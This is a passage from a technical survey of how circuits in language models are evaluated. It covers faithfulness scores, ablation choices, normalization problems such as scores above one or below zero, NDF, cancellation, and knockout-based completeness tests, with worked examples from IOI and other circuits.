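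Some researchers still average the ratios, including Punzo and colleagues in their study of people and things. They used a 0.5 margin to select pairs for discovery, but their evaluation includes pairs below it. In every pair, the clean prompt scores above 0 and the corrupted one below 0, so each denominator is positive, but it can still be tiny. In one variant of the task, where the model has to continue with a named person or thing, their circuit for Llama 3.2 3B has an average faithfulness of 1.54, while the circuits for the other three models score 1.02 or 1.03. The 1.54 could come from a few pairs with very small denominators or from a circuit that overshoots on most pairs. The median or the ratio of averages would help to distinguish these explanations.

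### The docstring and sports circuits

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) gives an example beyond the IOI circuit. It studies how a small model without MLP layers completes the documentation of a Python function. For a function with the arguments `file`, `run` and `client`, in that order, the model should write `client` next once the documentation has described `file` and `run`. The score was the percentage of prompts on which the right argument has the highest logit. The circuit got 58% and the full model 56%, but Heimersheim and Janiak wrote more cautiously that the circuit recovers only up to half of the model's performance.

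The original researchers specified the circuit's edges and token positions, but they tested it by patching whole heads at every position. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, still with activations from other prompts, the circuit looked considerably worse. With mean ablation, the same edges looked considerably better. Distinguishing between token positions lowered the scores for both nodes and edges, which Miller and colleagues take as a sign that important computation happens at positions the circuit leaves out.

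That last result depends partly on a reconstruction. According to *Docstring official*, a page in the documentation of AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' software library, the original post left some positions unspecified, and in those cases the library includes every position within a stretch of the prompt. This should favor the circuit, since it keeps more than a narrower reading would. In the IOI circuit, by contrast, ignoring token positions and ablating at every position consistently gave lower scores.

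The third circuit comes from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Each prompt gives one example and ends with an unfinished sentence about another athlete, such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of". The score is the percentage of prompts on which the right sport has the highest logit among football, baseball and basketball.

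Miller and colleagues found that mean ablation and resample ablation give very different results for this circuit. Mean-ablating the whole model, which leaves an empty circuit, gives about 33% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Resample-ablating the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement activations always come from an athlete who plays a different sport, and they steer the model towards that sport. The circuit also scores 0% under resample ablation. A circuit with 30% accuracy would therefore be no better than an empty one under mean ablation, but would be an improvement under resample ablation. This is another reason to report the empty circuit's score alongside the circuit's.

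The 0% score does not refute Nanda and colleagues, who were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit. Ablating the circuit while leaving everything else intact destroys the model's performance under both kinds of ablation, which supports their narrower claim.

### What the score measures

Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit's components, because the ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. In IOI, the model has to work out that a name should come next and then choose the right name. A mean over ABC sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, since that is true of every ABC sentence, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Zero ablation removes both kinds of information, so the circuit has to do the whole task.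 The reference set matters as much as the type of ablation, since a mean over ordinary web text would also remove most of the information that a name comes next.

They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program directly into a transformer's weights. The program outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the token positions from this edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's activation with one from another prompt doesn't change the output, and a circuit without the edge is still faithful. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the same circuit is no longer faithful. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions is part of the task, which can't be determined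 from the prompts alone.

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers test a circuit at the level at which they specify it, with edge ablation for a set of edges and position-specific ablation for a circuit that names token positions. For the remaining choices, they often see no clearly correct option, so they ask researchers to describe the procedure precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. For example, readers can interpret a score of 87% if the paper says it came from node-level mean ablation over seven ABC prompts per template, but not if it reports only "87% faithful".

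Mueller and colleagues responded to this problem in MIB by standardizing the test. They cite Miller and colleagues' point that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. MIB therefore assigns fixed counterfactual prompts to each test prompt and scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation, regardless of how it was found. When measuring a circuit's size, MIB also counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so the size of a node-level circuit includes the extra connections it keeps.

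Using the same test makes scores comparable across papers. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates a new method on MIB's tasks with Llama 3.1 and takes the results for existing methods from the MIB paper. But the scores still depend on the ablation used to find the circuit. In MIB, circuits found with counterfactual ablation score better than circuits found with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because counterfactual ablation is closer to the test conditions. A low MIB score for a circuit found with mean ablation may therefore mean that the circuit is poor, or that it was found under conditions less like the test.

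## Faithfulness above one, below zero and by cancellation

A standard test makes scores comparable but doesn't keep them between 0 and 1. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) measured normalized faithfulness for circuits in three language models on four tasks. Of its 817 values, 125 fell outside that range, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49. Scores near 1 need checking too, because errors can cancel across prompts or across ablated components.

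### Scores above one

A score above 1 usually occurs because the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, like the negative name movers in IOI. The more these components cancel the helpful ones in the full model, the higher the score. Suppose the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 and the helpful components add 6. If the opposing components subtract 1, the full model reaches 5, and a circuit with only the helpful components scores 6/5 = 1.20. If they subtract 4, the full model reaches 2 and the same circuit scores 3.00.

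Ambiguous sentences are a natural place to find such a balance. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied how Pythia-70M reads garden path sentences, which suggest one structure but turn out to have another. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this type NP/Z. The circuit's nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as many units that are rarely active and easier to interpret. They kept the 65 features with an estimated effect above 0.1, and this circuit scored 3.48.

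They think the circuit lacks many of the features that push towards the comma, which count as negative effects here. They selected features by absolute effect size, so the missing ones must have had individual estimates below the threshold, but many weak effects can add up to a large one. Averaging per-sentence ratios over only 24 sentences may also have raised the result.

For another type of garden path sentence, such as "The guitarist knew the song", the same procedure found a circuit of 155 features that scored 0.20. A score close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features, too many to annotate by hand, so Hanna and Mueller don't claim to have the full mechanism. To support a narrower claim about the most influential features, they raised or lowered those features in the running model. This reversed the model's preferred reading, while doing the same to random features did not.

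### Adding components can lower the score

When Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold to include more features, the score approached 1, but not steadily. Components with opposing effects are enough to explain this. In the invented example below, the full model's logit difference is 4, the empty circuit's is 0, and the circuit gains components in order of absolute effect.

| Components in the circuit | Effect of the newest one | Circuit's logit difference | Score |
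|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | +1 | 4 | 1.00 |

The smallest circuit that reaches 85% has one component, but the circuit with two falls well below that threshold. A paper that reports the smallest circuit above a threshold should therefore also give the scores at neighbouring sizes. Ranking by signed effect would give a smoother curve but match the full model less well, since the score would rise to 2.00 at three components and return to 1.00 only after the two opposing components were added.

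### Scores below zero

A negative score means the circuit does worse than the empty one. This happens when the circuit keeps components that push towards the wrong answer without those that normally outweigh them. If the metric is 0 for the empty circuit and 4 for the full model, a circuit whose components contribute −1 in total scores −0.25.

Rai and colleagues found a clear case of negative faithfulness in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names, and kept the top 5% of edges, about 1,600. The circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and −0.47 on IOI. Their corrupted IOI prompts introduce a third name, so the empty circuit's logit difference should be near 0. If the full model's logit difference on their prompts is close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, this score means the circuit favours "John" by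 about 1.7 logits.

That circuit came from a different task, so its bad score on IOI is no surprise. Negative scores on a circuit's own task are more worrying. Rai and colleagues also tested edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate every edge's importance at once instead of ablating edges one by one. Of 59 EAP circuits scored on the data they were meant to explain, 17 scored below 0.3, including four that scored zero or less. The worst, for a version of IOI with three names, scored −0.85. Ablating edges directly for the same model and task version gave a circuit that scored 1.06. Small circuits that reproduce the behaviour therefore exist, and the negative score reflects a poor ranking of edges.

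### When the gap is small

An error of $\delta$ in the circuit's logit difference moves the normalized score by $\delta$ divided by the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. An error of 0.2 logits therefore moves the score by 0.05 when the gap is 4, but by 2 when the gap is 0.1.

The highest value that Rai and colleagues recorded, 2.49, arose because the empty circuit did almost as well as the full model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompts in this version of the task list objects in coloured boxes ("The medicine is in purple box, the rose is in orange box") and ask what one box contains. The gap was probably small because the full model gave the right object on only 57% of prompts.

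To measure how unstable each score was, Rai and colleagues drew two random resamples of the 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. They took the 95th percentile of the differences as a noise floor. The median floor was 0.056 and most floors were far below 0.2, but the floor for the coloured boxes was about 1.22, so they dropped the comparison that depended on it. This check needs only the per-prompt results that researchers already have.

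Small gaps are more common when researchers look for a circuit behind one prompt, since no averaging takes place. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, did this for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their corrupted prompt keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" In the three marketing questions below, the metric is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. (Wu and Barez computed the scores before rounding, so the rounded inputs give slightly different results.)

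| Question | Edges in the circuit | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Normalized score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 1, the gap between $m(M)$ and $m(\emptyset)$ is only 0.12, so a circuit that exceeds the model by 0.14 scores above 2. On question 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so the denominator is negative and the circuit scores above 1 despite doing worse than the full model. A score above 1 therefore means "better than the model" only when $m(M)$ is larger than $m(\emptyset)$.

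### Bounding the score with NDF

The last column of the table holds Wu and Barez's replacement, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF). It measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction, as a share of the gap, and caps the deviation at 1:

$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M)-m(C)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}\right|,\; 1\right) = 1 - \min\left(|1-f(C)|,\; 1\right),$$

where $f(C)$ is the normalized score. Circuits with normalized scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both get an NDF of 0.8, and anything at or below 0, or at or above 2, gets 0. NDF therefore suits the goal of matching the model and penalizes a circuit that outperforms it.

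The cap stops a few extreme values from dominating an average. Wu and Barez report that even averaged over 152 astronomy questions, the normalized score jumped up and down as circuits grew, which made it useless for tracking progress, while NDF was much more stable. But NDF keeps the same denominator, so when the gap is tiny, even an excellent circuit can get an NDF of 0. NDF is 0 both for the circuit for question 1, which misses the model by 0.14, and for the circuit for question 3, which misses it by 1.09.

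The cap also discards information. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding and evaluating circuits, reports a refusal circuit that recovered 85% of the refusal gap under counterfactual patching but pushed the model towards complying under a harsher ablation. A score with a floor at zero would make the circuit look inactive under that ablation, when it actually reverses the behaviour. Rai and colleagues print all their values unclipped for a similar reason. NDF is better used alongside the raw score than in its place.

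Some evidence suggests that a high NDF is useful in practice. Wu and Barez took 32 sentences on which GPT-2 small strongly prefers a stereotypical pronoun, found ten circuits for each, and switched off the gender-related features they identified in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average for the highest-NDF circuits and by 0.23 for the lowest. *CircuitKIT* reports the opposite for ordinary patching scores in a different use, pruning. Across ten ways of ranking components, the rankings with higher faithfulness tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78).

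### Errors that cancel across prompts

A score near 1 can result from averaging large errors in opposite directions. In this invented example, the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt and the empty circuit's is 0.

| Prompt | Circuit's logit difference | Normalized score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
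| Average | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The circuit is wrong by at least 70% of the gap on every prompt, yet its average score is perfect. Since the denominators are equal, averaging before or after dividing gives the same result here. Averaging the absolute deviations, as NDF does, reveals the errors.

Counting how many scores reach a minimum doesn't reveal which ones are far above one. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which extracts circuits of up to 50 neurons from a small model trained on children's stories, reports an average faithfulness of 1.01 at 20 neurons, with 14 of 16 circuits reaching at least 0.95. A circuit scoring 1.5 would also pass that threshold, so an upper limit or the spread of the scores would be needed to show how closely the circuits match the full model.

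Prompts can also rely on different mechanisms, and a single circuit may then cover several of them. Rai and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit they found for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, the task of recalling which object is in which box. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The result depends on the search method, since the mixed circuit found with EAP scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

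Prompts for a single task can vary in ways that are easy to overlook. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, changing features such as sentence structure or the number of names, and checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Allowing for the noise floor, the circuits transferred in both directions in only 43 of 136 pairs. They transferred in one direction in 86 pairs and in neither direction in seven. In one case with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the prompt listed eight objects, and the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuit found for those questions scored 0.93.

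Their proposed fix is to estimate the importance of every edge for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar estimates, and find one circuit per cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the clusters mostly separated the two variants, and in four of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. It can suggest when a dataset contains several mechanisms, but it can't yet show that a dataset contains only one.

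### What a random circuit scores

Judging a faithfulness score requires knowing what a random circuit of the same size scores on the same test. Zero on the normalized scale is the empty circuit's score, which is a different baseline.

With NDF, random circuits score above 0 partly because of the formula. Suppose a random circuit has normalized scores of −1.5, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.9 on five questions, which average 0. The NDF values are 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.10, because the floor sets the negative scores to 0 while the two positive scores still earn credit by chance.

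Wu and Barez measured an NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2 for random circuits on MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and about the same for the circuits' complements. They explain that the original and corrupted prompts both contain the answer options, so the model spreads its logits over the options either way, and on some questions a poor circuit comes closer to the model than the corrupted run does.

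This baseline changes how their main result looks. On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges (1.3% of the model) have an average NDF of about 0.6. If random circuits get 0.2, these circuits cover half the distance from random to perfect. The 5,000-edge circuits they found in a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, have an NDF of 0.4, which covers a quarter of the distance if the baseline is the same there.

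Wu and Barez's Best-of-N method builds one circuit from the original question and one from each of nine paraphrases, scores all ten on the original question, and keeps the best. Picking the best of ten raises the score even when all ten are poor, so the fair comparison is the best of ten random circuits. Wu and Barez ran this comparison, and the random circuits' best score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. The 0.6 is therefore well above what selection alone achieves.

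*Sparse Transformer* also reports a random reference, but for a different test. Ablating 11 random neurons leaves the probability of the correct word at 99.8% of its original value, whereas ablating a 20-neuron circuit typically cuts it to 12%. This shows that the circuit's neurons matter more than random ones, but not what 20 random neurons would score if they were the only ones kept.

Those two comparisons can give sharply different results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, compared a circuit of attention heads with control sets. One Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept 70% of its accuracy when all heads except the "near-zero" controls were set to zero. On several languages, these control heads scored higher on this test than the circuit. Yet ablating the control heads reduced accuracy by only 6%, much less than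 ablating the circuit did. The paper suggests that a high score under zero ablation can reflect redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere with the answer.

### Ablations that cancel

A circuit test can ablate thousands of components at once. If some ablations raise the logit difference and others lower it, the result can match the full model's logit difference even though the ablated components matter.

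An invented model has five components and a logit difference of 4, which falls to 0 when all five are ablated. Ablating the components one at a time changes the logit difference by −4, −3, −2, +1 and +4, and these changes are additive. A circuit that keeps only the first component scores 1.00, because the other four ablations sum to −3 − 2 + 1 + 4 = 0 and leave the logit difference at 4. The first component therefore appears to do the whole task, although ablating any one of the others from the intact model changes the logit difference by 1 to 4.

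A coincidence like this is unlikely for a circuit that someone proposed in advance, but it becomes likely when an algorithm searches for ablations that give a good score. With 20 components there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible circuits. If their scores were spread evenly between −5 and 7, about 1,700 of them would land within 0.01 of a perfect score. Methods that rank edges by estimated importance are less prone to this, since they propose one circuit for each size. Methods that train a mask to keep the task loss low are more prone to it, because the training rewards any combination of ablations that gives the right output.

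### The weight-sparse models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which prompted a debate about this problem, trains transformers in which almost all weights are zero. It then prunes each model on a narrow task by learning which nodes can be set to their mean activation without losing performance. The remaining circuits are readable, and smaller than those from ordinary models at the same task loss.

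In an informal replication on small models, a researcher found that weight-sparse models usually yielded smaller circuits, but also found several signs that the pruned circuits don't work the way the full models do.

One test compared a real task with a nonsense version of it. In the real task, the model continued a sentence like "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, which the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find. But a method that can also find circuits for behaviours the model lacks gives weak evidence that any particular circuit is real.

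The pruned circuits also work differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit for the pronoun task, the same head attends equally to every word, but its output is still correct because the few nodes left in it respond almost only to names. Another node responds to male names in the full model and, with the opposite sign, to female names in the pruned circuit.

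The most direct evidence comes from new prompts. In a simplified IOI task, the model must choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two names. Every prompt used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could solve the task either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right on 81% of prompts where both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the opposite of the second name. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 runs that reached a low loss. Many of these circuits got almost every same-gender prompt wrong, as they would if they chose the opposite of the second name.

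Part of the explanation may be layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model produces its output. Pruning removes most of what the components write, so the stream shrinks and the normalization amplifies what is left. A few nodes that contribute little in the full model can then determine the answer.

The replication is limited evidence against the original work. It used zero ablation, because that gave smaller circuits, while the original used mean ablation. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The criticism also concerns the pruning step, not whether training with sparse weights makes models easier to understand.

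*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes its circuits as "by no means maximally faithful" and reports that they fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap shouldn't matter. It defends mean ablation as a reasonable compromise because, in early experiments, activation patching gave good scores more easily but produced less complete and less satisfying circuits. That is a reason to choose mean ablation over activation patching, but the effects of mean-ablating many nodes at once can still cancel.

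### Partial ablation

One proposed remedy records layer normalization's scaling factors in the full model and reuses them in the pruned one, to stop normalization from amplifying the remaining nodes. In the replication, this made the circuits much larger at the same loss. They generalized better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so the change doesn't solve the problem by itself.

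Another researcher, who works on splitting a model's weights into simpler parts, described the same cancellation in that setting and proposed ablating only some of the components outside the circuit, chosen either at random or by an adversary to do the most damage. The five-component example has four components outside the circuit, so there are 16 ways to choose which to ablate. Only two of them, ablating none and ablating all four, leave the logit difference at 4. Across all 16, the logit difference is off by 2.25 logits on average, more than half of the model's total.

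The misses have to be measured as absolute deviations. In this example the positive and negative misses cancel exactly, so the average score over the 16 choices is again 1.00.

In the adversarial version, an adversary that can choose a different ablation for every prompt may break a good circuit by exploiting random noise in the components outside it. The researcher's group therefore makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts.

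Partial ablation suits the goal of matching the model, because the circuit must include any component whose removal moves the output in either direction. The resulting circuits will be larger.

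## Testing completeness with knockouts

The completeness test removes parts of the circuit itself, whereas partial ablation varies what happens outside it. Researchers knock out the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether the two still behave similarly. Wang and colleagues introduced this test to catch circuits that are faithful but incomplete, like the one-route circuit in their imaginary model.

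### How a faithful circuit misses a route

That model combines the results of two identical routes, $C_1$ and $C_2$, with an OR operation, so it succeeds if at least one of them works.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, explain why automated searches tend to find only part of an OR gate, in which node B is active whenever A1 or A2 is active. ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, might start by corrupting the edge from A1. A2 keeps B active, so the output doesn't change and ACDC deletes the edge. When it then corrupts the edge from A2, B switches off, so ACDC keeps that edge. In the other order, it would have kept the edge from A1. EAP estimates the importance of each edge while all the others are intact, so it finds neither.

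A search in the opposite direction starts from a corrupted run and restores clean activations. Restoring either A1 or A2 is enough to activate B, so this search finds both edges. Chen and colleagues combined the two directions on GPT-2 small. On IOI, the edges that only the restoring search found came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as expected of interchangeable routes. The combined circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, so a faithfulness score would not have revealed the missing edges.

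### The incompleteness score

Let $K$ be a set of nodes from the circuit. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with $K$ ablated as well, and $M \setminus K$ is the full model with only $K$ ablated. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the incompleteness score for $K$ is

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

A circuit is complete if this score is small for every subset $K$ of $C$, from the empty set to the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for "small".

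Suppose the logit difference in the OR model is 4 when at least one route works and 0 when neither does.

| Claimed circuit | $K$ | Circuit without $K$ | Model without $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $C_1$ | $C_1$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_1$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit $C_1$ is perfectly faithful, but knocking it out shows that it omits a route, because the model still has $C_2$ while the circuit has no components left. When $K$ is the whole circuit, $F(M \setminus K)$ is the performance of the model with the circuit ablated, which many later papers measure on its own.

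### Choosing what to knock out

A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) subsets, and testing each one requires two runs over the prompts. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that testing every combination of components is infeasible even with fast approximations, and suggests greedy search as a compromise. Wang and colleagues used three methods to look for sets with high scores.

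Random sampling makes every subset of the circuit equally likely, so a sampled subset of a 26-head circuit contains 13 heads on average. Knocking out this many heads may destroy the behaviour in both the circuit and the model, and the two then agree no matter what the circuit leaves out.

With class knockouts, $K$ is a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. If the circuit lacks the heads that can stand in for that class, its performance should fall much further than the model's.

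Greedy search builds $K$ one head at a time:

1. Start with an empty $K$.
2. Draw $k$ heads at random from the heads in the circuit that are not yet in $K$.
3. For each of these heads, compute the incompleteness score with that head added to $K$.
4. Add the head that gives the highest score, and return to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

Wang and colleagues used $k = 10$ for the 26-head circuit and $k = 5$ for the 13-head circuit, which omits backup and negative name movers, so that both searches had a similar amount of randomness. They ran the search ten times and kept the five sets with the highest scores, including sets from intermediate rounds.

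Anyone who re-implements the search should follow the paper's text rather than the pseudocode in its appendix. The text describes maximizing the incompleteness score, while the pseudocode picks the head whose removal changes $F(C \setminus K)$ the most, without running the full model. That rule could pick a head that matters equally to the circuit and the model, which would leave the incompleteness score unchanged.

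### Results for the IOI circuit

The random sets and class knockouts all gave small scores, which suggested that the 26-head circuit was complete. But greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The match with the circuit's 87% faithfulness is a coincidence.) At a score of 3.09, the circuit and the model differ by a factor of about 22 in the odds between the two names. The search tries only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so the worst score could be higher.

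The four sets that Wang and colleagues list each contain four to seven heads from several classes. One consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and another of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Nothing obvious connects the heads in each set, so although the circuit fails to match the model under these knockouts, it is hard to tell from the scores what the circuit lacks.

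The 13-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues call naïve, also leaves out two of the induction heads and one duplicate token head. It is the more faithful of the two circuits, but random sets and class knockouts easily show that it is incomplete, because the model's logit difference stays much higher than the circuit's. These two tests favour the larger circuit, whereas greedy search, which looks for the worst case, gave similarly large incompleteness scores for both. The greedy search results alone would therefore hide the difference between the circuits, but without them the 26-head circuit would look complete.

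Later papers have used parts of this procedure. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) tests a circuit that Llama-7B uses to track entities in a text. Its knockouts include ten random subsets, and it concludes that the circuit is "not perfectly complete", possibly because of backup heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examines IOI circuits in fine-tuned models and knocks out whole classes of heads. The original IOI circuit did well on class knockouts too, so good scores on them are weak evidence of completeness. Chen and colleagues cite earlier warnings that a small sample of subsets gives unreliable results, and ablate the whole circuit instead.

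### The backup name movers

The backup name movers were revealed by a class knockout, which reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, this time in the damaged model. They kept eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and two others copy both names equally. The knockout also weakened the negative name movers' opposition to the right answer, and one of them began to favour it.

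Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this compensation again. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups do the compensating. The backups are also somewhat active in the intact model, where they directly contribute 0.57.

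Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is a poor way to find these backups. When Gong and colleagues ranked the heads by the effect of ablating each one, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their own method ablates each head with and without the name movers present, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is without them. This raised the figure to 94%.

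### Do backups belong in the circuit?

Mueller uses an example from the philosophy of causation to separate two kinds of redundancy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle together, and either alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's plays no part, although it would have broken the bottle had she missed.

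The two routes in the OR model are a case of overdetermination. Both operate on every prompt, so a description that omits one is incomplete. Backup heads are closer to preemption, because they do much less until someone disables the name movers. A description of how GPT-2 small handles ordinary prompts could reasonably give them a small part or leave them out. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in large language models but not yet overdetermination. The incompleteness score compares only outputs under knockouts, so a circuit that omits the second route scores as incomplete in either case.

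The main argument for including backups is that circuits are supposed to predict the effects of interventions, such as switching off the name movers. Mueller adds that models may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so ignoring redundant components would bias the overall picture of what models do. Gong and colleagues argue that a causal explanation of a model with backups has to describe how other parts take over when one fails.

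One objection is that compensation doesn't always come from particular components. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of models on samples of ordinary text. They found compensation in all the families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the effect of the lost head. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the amplifying effect of layer normalization, and adding more heads to a circuit can't account for that part. Layer normalization seems to matter less on IOI. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization at its values from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effect.

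The cause of the compensation is still unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, but in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer partly made up for the loss. Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, although it may still contribute in GPT-2 small.

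Researchers can leave open whether backups belong in the circuit by listing the primary heads and the backups separately and reporting scores with and without the backups.

### A toy model with a backup

Niels and Iván examined these criteria in a post on the forum LessWrong, using small invented models. In one model with three nodes, A does half of the task, and either B1 or B2 can do the other half. B1 normally inhibits B2, but B2 takes over if B1 is ablated. Each half of the task adds 0.5 to $F$, so $F(M) = 1$. The table gives the resulting incompleteness scores for every possible circuit.

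| Circuit | $F(C)$ | Score with nothing knocked out | Highest score | Knockout that gives the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | all give 0 |
| A, B1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | B1 |
| A, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | B2 |
| B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | nothing |
| B1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | B1 |
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | B2 |
| empty | 0 | 1 | 1 | nothing |

The circuit with A and B1 is perfectly faithful. Knocking out B1 leaves only A in the circuit, which then scores 0.5. In the full model, B2 takes over and the score stays at 1. Only the circuit with all three nodes passes the test. Niels and Iván call the requirement to include every backup "a design decision" that one can argue for or against.

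The post's table lists the empty circuit as complete, which is wrong by Wang and colleagues' definition. $K$ can be the empty set, and the score is then $|0 - 1| = 1$. The error may come from the post's notation, which can be read as requiring $K$ to be smaller than $C$. The empty circuit has no smaller subset. That reading would also rule out $K = C_1$, the knockout that exposes the missing route in the OR model.

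### Objections to the score

Niels and Iván argue that the formula doesn't match the plain meaning of completeness, which is that the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. Part of their complaint is that completeness includes faithfulness. With nothing knocked out, the incompleteness score is $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is the faithfulness gap, so an unfaithful circuit is automatically incomplete. This accounts for five of the seven failures in the toy model. The other two are the faithful circuits that lack a backup, which the test was designed to catch. For the 26-head IOI circuit, the faithfulness gap can account for at most 0.46 of the worst score of 3.09, so at least 2.63 must come from the circuit and the model reacting differently to the knockout.

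Gong and colleagues avoid the overlap by comparing those reactions directly. They measure how far the knockout lowers the logit difference,

$$r(C) = F(C) - F(C \setminus K),$$

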